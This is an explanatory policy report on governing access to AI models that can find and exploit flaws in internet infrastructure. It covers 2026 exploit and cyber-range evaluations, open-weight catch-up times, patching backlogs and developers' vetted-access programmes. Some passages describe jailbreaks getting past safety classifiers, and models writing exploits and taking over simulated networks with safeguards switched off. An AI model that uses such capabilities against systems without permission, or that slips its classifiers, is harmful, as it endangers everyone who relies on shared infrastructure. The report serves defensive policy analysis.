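# Who should govern access to AI capabilities that threaten shared internet infrastructure

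## What is being decided, and who could decide it?

Shared internet infrastructure is the set of protocols, name and routing systems, encryption and widely reused software that everyone who uses the internet depends on. Some AI models can find flaws in this infrastructure and write working attacks that exploit them. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws. Such abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve protective or civilian purposes as well as harmful ones. Whoever controls access to these models has a large influence on whether defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should hold that control.

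### What everyone shares

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), an international panel of former officials, researchers and industry figures, tried to list the parts of the internet that most deserve protection. It asked experts to rate types of infrastructure from zero (no special protection) to ten (essential). Every type scored between 6.02 and 9.01, so the survey did little to shorten the list. GCSC's resulting *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) has four parts: data routing, the systems of names and numbers, the cryptography behind security and identity, and physical cables. Where the danger is a flaw in code or in a protocol, cables matter less and widely reused software matters more. The commission gave such software no heading of its own, though a flaw in it spreads in much the same way as a flaw in the systems it did list. Four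 examples show how.

The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address that computers use to find one another. A phone asks a resolver, often a server run by its internet provider, to look up the name. The resolver works down a hierarchy in which the root servers point it to the servers for ".org", and those point it to the server that holds the address. No single body runs all of this. CentralNic Registry (2021), a company in the domain name business, counted 1,517 top-level domains (endings such as ".org") under 792 operators. A non-profit organisation, ICANN, controls the list of top-level domains, and five regional registries manage the numeric addresses. If an attacker can get a resolver to accept a false answer, the people who depend on it, few of whom know what software it runs, can type the right name and arrive at the attacker's machine.

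Routing carries the data once the address is known. The internet consists of about 74,000 independently operated networks, according to the White House's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024), and they coordinate through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and traffic follows the resulting routes. Three engineers sketched the protocol in 1989 and did not design it with security in mind, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. The basic protocol cannot check that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. Later additions can, but only where networks adopt them. In 2018 MainOne, an internet provider in Nigeria, misconfigured its routes, which sent Google's traffic through Russia and China and disrupted Google's services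 for more than an hour, according to the trade publication TechTarget. Most of the people affected had no dealings with MainOne. The same year, thieves deliberately diverted traffic and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from users of the website MyEtherWallet.

Certificates identify who is at the other end of a connection, which encryption alone does not do. A certificate authority, usually a company or a non-profit, checks that an applicant controls a website and then signs a digital statement tying the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Since an authority on that list can generally sign for any site, a weakness at one authority endangers sites that never did business with it. A flaw in the code that checks the signatures can be worse, because it may let an attacker pass off a forged certificate to everyone who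 uses that code.

The last example is Log4j, a free library that records what a program is doing. Few people outside the software trade had heard of it before December 2021. Libraries are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software, and many are open source, so anyone may read, copy and reuse them. The *Log4j Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes Log4j as part of thousands of other software packages, and the Board put the number of systems containing it in the millions. A flaw in such a library is hard to get rid of even after the maintainers (the people who look after the code) have published a fix. Companies often do not know which of their products contain the library, sometimes because it sits inside another component they bought. *Log4shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities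 in Open Source Libraries* (2022), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, calls such flaws "endemic". They can turn up in new products months or years after a safe version is available.

People can choose their bank, phone and perhaps browser, but not the networks between the phone and the bank or the logging library on the bank's server. They therefore cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer product, and depend on strangers to make repairs. *New Sages Unrivalled*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that millions of developers around the world maintain the code in daily use. A company can invite testers to attack its own website, but nobody can give that permission on behalf of everyone who uses shared infrastructure such as BGP, the protocol that routes traffic between networks, because no one owns it in the same sense.

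Shared internet infrastructure overlaps with what governments call critical infrastructure, but the two are not the same. Gordon Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the common definition of critical infrastructure as systems, such as dams, power supply and food supply, whose failure would severely harm national security, the economy or public health and safety. A power plant has an operator who is responsible for it, but a library in the plant's software may be maintained by a handful of volunteers and also be running in a hospital on another continent.

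### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a protocol that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of such flaws, lists their causes in its reference page *Vulnerability* as programming mistakes, design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. BGP is designed so that routers trust their neighbours, which means software can follow the protocol perfectly and still accept a false route.

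An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability or makes it harmless. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it; the name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare. Users have no patch to install against a zero-day, which makes it valuable to criminals and intelligence agencies.

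Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in the same way. They read the code or feed a program unusual inputs, notice behaviour that should be impossible, and work out the cause. They then usually show that the flaw is real, often with a small exploit. A defender sends this demonstration to the maintainers, who use it to locate the fault and later to confirm that the patch works, but an attacker can develop it into a break-in. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is therefore useful to both, and its developer (the company that trains and serves it) cannot easily remove the skills that help attackers while keeping those that help defenders.

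After a vulnerability is discovered, an attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target, while the defender has to write a patch that breaks nothing else and get it onto every affected machine. Organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install released patches, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In the defender's favour, turning a vulnerability into a reliable exploit has traditionally taken a lot of expert labour, and attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. If automation made exploits easy to produce, that protection would weaken. Automating patches as well would only partly make up for it, because installing them still takes people and time.

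According to the same article, finding vulnerabilities helps with patching almost as readily as with hacking, so giving defenders early access is a sensible response. Knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't provide an equally direct way to fix the problem. This difference limits how far any answer here applies to other dangers.

### Six decisions

"Controlling access" to a model covers at least six separate decisions: whether to release it at all, to whom, with which safeguards, for which uses, who may later revoke access, and who handles the flaws the model finds. One body could make all six. Project Glasswing is an early example of a developer making most of them by itself: Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model it withheld from the public.

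A developer deciding whether to release a model can keep it for internal use, offer it only to chosen users (restricted access), sell it to the public as a service, or publish its trained parameters as an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Publishing the parameters also largely settles the other questions, because once copies are in circulation, no one can recall them or reliably limit what people do with them.

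Restricted access requires an access list, the set of organisations or people admitted. The dispute is about how many to admit as much as which ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* contrasts a tightly gated design, which gives a short list of trusted partners early or fuller access, with a "verified-but-broad" one, which admits many users after checking who they are. A short list is easier to monitor, but it leaves out most of the people who maintain the code.

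Safeguards determine what users can get from the model once they have access. The usual safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these checks. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders, who may need the same exploit code it is meant to block. Rules about uses can reduce this conflict, for example by allowing a hospital to scan only its own systems, but someone then has to verify that the systems belong to the hospital.

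Revoking access to a model gets less attention than releasing it, although users may have built their defences around the model by the time access is revoked. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian complains that there are no rules at all for how anyone could switch such a model off. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which has an interest in keeping access because it makes the Firefox browser, but the gap he describes does not depend on that interest. A rule would have to specify who can give the order, on what evidence, how much notice users get and where they can appeal.

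The last decision would remain even if nobody outside the developer could use the model. Once a model has found thousands of vulnerabilities, anyone with the list can exploit them without the model. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a vulnerability, then tells the public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Somebody still has to set the deadline, choose whom to warn when a thousand products share a flaw, and decide whether a government may see the list before the vulnerabilities are fixed.

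### Possible deciders

For any of these decisions there are six broad possibilities.

- The developer alone: the company that trained the model sets the terms and can change them, within the general law.
- An industry group: several companies agree on common terms and hold one another to them by contract or pledge.
- A national government: a ministry, agency or court decides for the companies and users within its legal reach, through licences, orders or statute.
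- An international body: states give a joint organisation the power to set terms or to check that countries and companies keep them.
- A mixture: different bodies take different decisions, or one body decides within limits that another has set.
- Nobody: the developer publishes the model openly, and every later choice falls to whoever downloads it.

The six decisions could be divided among different bodies in many ways. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks including cybersecurity. Such a rule would affect decisions about release and safeguards, but would not by itself determine who belongs on an access list.

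Companies, non-profits, universities and governments each already run part of the internet. The GCSC (2022) defended this arrangement on practical grounds, arguing that states cannot keep cyberspace stable without substantial help from others. This supports including companies and technical bodies in the decision, but not giving any one of them the final say.

### The organisations involved

Seven organisations appear repeatedly in the events of 2026. Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude models, including Mythos and Fable. OpenAI, its main American rival, develops the GPT models and runs its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for users who do defensive security work.

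The US Commerce Department administers many of the country's export controls, the laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign places or people. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government renamed the centre in 2026, and its page at NIST, the department's standards institute, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

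The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It has also built powerful hacking tools, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, so it has reasons to want flaws repaired but also to want some left open. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian agency for cyber defence and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure nationwide. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI, develops and tests ways to reduce them, and shares the results with governments.

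## What can AI now do to shared infrastructure, and how long would a restriction hold?

Restricting a model can protect shared infrastructure only while the model can do damage that freely available tools cannot. Tests from 2026 show fairly clearly what the strongest models can do and how quickly open-weight models catch up. It is less clear how quickly the world repairs its software, although the value of any restriction depends on it.

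### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They let it read the code, run the program and write a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

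The model found old flaws in software that experts had examined extensively. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service relies on. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws in total, though the model itself rated the severity of most of them. Human experts had by then reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent.

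The bigger change was in exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have a working one the next morning.

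Anthropic sells Mythos Preview, so tests designed by others are stronger evidence than its own. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any in the same set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. With a limit of two hours per task and some of the software's usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the designers of ExploitBench checked the transcripts. Epoch AI, a research group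 that compared results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers will gain the same skills just by building better models, and the first developer to have them can't prevent that by keeping its methods secret.

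### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

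The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been every 8 months. The current pace is uncertain because the estimates rely on only a few of the longest tasks, and the newest models solve nearly all of those.

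AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no route planted for an attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) lists 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

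These conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that public users face. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The Last Ones has no active defenders either, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms, whereas real intruders lose their access when somebody notices them. The results show that the models can find and follow a long path through a network, but not how often they would do so without being caught.

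A company network is also not shared infrastructure. The exploit benchmarks come closer, since V8 and the Linux kernel run on an enormous number of machines, but none of these tests measures an attack on routing or the domain name system as they operate on the live internet. The best evidence about shared infrastructure comes from actual discoveries. In autumn 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, The Next Web reported in October. That same autumn, Google DeepMind announced weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA encryption that its AI agents had helped find.

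### How far behind the open-weight models are

Rival companies are the first to match a restricted model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones range in 2 of 10 runs within a month of the Mythos announcement, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was vanishing faster than expected. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had solved the range. Their developers still control those models, so the time until open-weight models catch up is a better measure of how long a restriction holds.

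AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from separate short tasks, where the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

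When UK AISI and the US institute CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, it reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average and finished it once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wider gap on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 cases and the leading models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tasks, mainly because they sustain long operations more reliably.

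Moonshot's next model closed much of the gap on network attacks. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kimi finished the first range, which has antivirus software on every machine, in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, which is a tie given so few attempts. Neither model solved the Zero Energy range. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, a lag within the span that AISI had estimated in July. Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), but the model refused none of AISI's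 tasks.

About seven months after April, anyone could download a model in the Mythos class, at least for attacking networks. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that such models would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. The lag may be longer for exploit development, which matters most for widely reused software. AISI's comparison did not cover that skill, and Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in it. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027.

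American restrictions do not bind Moonshot, and companies outside China also release open models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models.

### How quickly maintainers repair flaws

When Anthropic published its April findings, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Much of the delay came before maintainers heard of the flaws, because Anthropic paid security contractors to check each serious report by hand to avoid overwhelming them. A model can produce reports far faster than people can confirm them, and someone who understands the code must then write the repair.

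Well-staffed projects can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single Firefox release, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Large companies pay many people to work on Linux and Firefox, but a library maintained by a few volunteers has no such staff to draw on.

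Installing patches is even slower. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours rather than the weeks or months that have been normal.

### What a head start is worth

A longer restriction gives defenders time to fix more flaws before attackers can use them. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders know of 1,000 flaws and fix half of those remaining every 60 days. After *t* days, 1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/60) flaws are still unfixed. A head start of 180 days would leave 125 flaws for attackers to use, while one of 30 days would leave about 707. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months would leave about 250 flaws at 4 months and about 90 at 7 months.

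The 60 days are an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 30 days | Unfixed after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 500 | 16 |
| 60 days | 707 | 125 |
| 120 days | 841 | 354 |

Doubling the speed of repair helps as much as doubling the head start. A developer or government can do little to slow Moonshot, but it can pay people to check reports and write patches.

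This calculation is too optimistic in several ways. Maintainers will probably fix the easy flaws first, so later halvings would take longer. It counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, although many machines won't have installed it. It also leaves out new discoveries, which would add to the backlog. With ten new reports a day and the same 60-day halving time, the backlog would never fall below about 870, however long the restriction lasted. Each repair would still remove a flaw that an attacker might have found.

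Anthropic commits to publishing the details of a vulnerability no later than 135 days after reporting it. That is about the same as the four and a half months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a restriction lasted that long, maintainers who received a report on its first day would see the flaw published at about the time a comparable model became more widely available.

### Whether restriction mainly slows defenders

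AISI describes the lag before open-weight models match the best closed models as a preparation period for defenders who have access to the closed ones. Somebody who downloads Kimi in November cannot exploit a flaw that Mozilla repaired in spring, provided that users have updated their browsers. Some critics conclude that restriction is pointless because the lag will last only months, and they are right about any plan that relies on the model staying scarce.

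Another objection is that restriction holds back defenders rather than attackers, who do not ask permission. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, and that it points to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. Defenders who obey the rules and aren't on the access list have to use less capable AI. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders already cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He is referring to automated defence in general, but an access list that leaves out most maintainers would add to the imbalance.

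The same NCSC findings also weaken this objection. Those attacks exploited only known weaknesses, so the victims needed to install existing patches more than they needed a better model for finding flaws. Most organisations can benefit from a restricted model without using it, because they receive the repairs that others make with it. Maintainers miss out on this benefit if no trusted partner has chosen to examine their project. The case for wider access is strongest for those maintainers, and much weaker for the ordinary companies that use their code.

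A temporary restriction makes infrastructure safer in the long run only if people use the time to repair it. A government that withdrew a model from everyone, including defenders, would stop the repairs that depend on it while open-weight developers kept catching up. A developer that kept a model to itself and reported no vulnerabilities would also waste the time. Even a well-run restriction is too short for some problems. Many networks still have not adopted the security additions to BGP, the internet's routing protocol, despite having had many years to do so, so a few months will not be enough to fix a weakness in the protocol's design.

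## How do AI developers decide who gets access?

In 2026 the leading American developers limited access to the cyber abilities of their most capable models in two ways. They gave some models only to chosen users, and they sold others to the public with safety classifiers that blocked much security work. Anthropic did both with the same underlying model.

### Project Glasswing's first partners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven launch partners. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Many partners had already been using the restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project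 Glasswing* (2026), the company admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic expected partners to search code for vulnerabilities, examine compiled programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks made with the system owner's permission.

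Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, including the Apache Software Foundation. Unlike the credits, this money can pay people to check reports or write patches.

In its April announcement, Anthropic described the organisations it had picked but gave no criteria for others to judge whether they qualified. It directed open-source maintainers to a separate programme where they could apply. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying is easier for a large company than for a volunteer who maintains a software library.

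Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners all have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

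Counting the people who depend on a piece of code is a sensible way to find shared infrastructure, and better than counting customers or revenue. But it is hard to do for libraries as deeply buried in other software as Log4j, so the projects that most deserve a place on a list of shared infrastructure may be the hardest to identify. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and public organisations might be the best home for the work in the medium term.

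### What Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that used the flaw to forge certificates, which would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

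Repairs in open-source software came much more slowly than discoveries. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
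| Patched | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or about one in seven, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most reports were recent. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the November total includes minor flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave for later, and 3,225 reports sent without an outside check. The November count may also miss some patches. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly, so the low share probably reflects a shortage of people to fix the flaws.

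Companies that scan their own code can patch flaws more easily than open-source projects can. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product then running on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. Access therefore helps partners most when they have both the right to change the code and the staff to do it. A volunteer project may benefit more from help with repairs than from access.

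Outsiders cannot easily check these results. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that anyone can later compare with the full description. Anthropic's lists of flaws have also been inconsistent. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 70 entries from the main public catalogue of flaws in one list and 82 in another. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing a catalogue entry, which could explain why both numbers were far below the 421 flaws that Anthropic then counted as fixed, but not why the two lists disagreed.

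### Programmes that take applications

OpenAI made a wider range of people eligible. Its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, checks who they are and then loosens its models' safeguards for them. In May it had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be much more skilled.

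OpenAI illustrated its access levels with a published flaw in React, a library for building websites. When a user requested a working exploit, the public version refused and the version for approved defenders wrote one. That version would not run the exploit against a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber did. In return for looser safeguards, OpenAI required members to use phishing-resistant logins, so that a thief could not get in by tricking someone into revealing a password.

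OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule lets a researcher attack a private copy of an open-source library, but not the internet's live routing system, which has no single owner to give permission.

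In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by 3 September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, mainly for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave Daybreak organisations the model first but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

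Google's approach was closer to the original Glasswing. In July it reserved a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through Google's patching tool, CodeMender. Google had published no selection criteria at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched a broader scheme, the Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders it prioritizes. Google then offered its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected Fairwind members first, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026).

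### Promote, manage or deny

All these programmes practise differential access, which means arranging access so that a model helps defenders more than attackers. It has three basic forms, and the choice depends on how dangerous the model is:

- Promote access: for lower-risk abilities, the developer encourages as many defenders as possible to use the model, through open release, subsidies or training.
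- Manage access: for medium risks, it checks users' identities and controls which abilities each of them gets.
- Deny by default: for the highest risks, it admits a few carefully vetted defenders and watches them closely.

Glasswing began as denial by default, while Trusted Access for Cyber is managed access. The $1 billion subsidy adds some promotion of access, for defenders who would otherwise not apply. The developers' models were broadly similar in strength, since GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated networks within a month. Much of the difference between a list of 50 and one of 2,000 therefore came from how each company judged the risk, as well as from what its model could do.

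Developers also have to decide who should get access first. Some defenders that many people depend on can't use a dangerous tool safely. Large technology companies usually can, but a small water utility may have nobody who can secure the model's login, let alone act on its findings. If a developer demands strict security from every organization it gives access to, it excludes some of those that attackers could damage most easily. It can instead offer these organizations a service in which a skilled firm uses the model for them.

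By October Anthropic had mostly moved to managed access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers with published criteria. Individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers, can apply for Defense Access with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. It requires background checks and proof of competence, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this top tier.

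The published criteria address much of the complaint that nobody could tell how to qualify. Anthropic still decides who gets access, and may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### A general release behind classifiers

Anthropic first offered a model of this class to the public on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with the strictest classifiers it had ever used. When the classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards.

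The classifiers have to draw a line somewhere between clearly harmless requests, such as fixing an ordinary bug, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Searching a program for vulnerabilities falls between the two. Fable 5's classifiers block this ambiguous work too. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier release.

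The margin reduces the number of dangerous requests allowed by mistake and limits the damage from a successful jailbreak. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly beyond what the developer allows. If the developer also blocks harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, whatever the user gains is probably harmless too. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once, would get past a margin of any size. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

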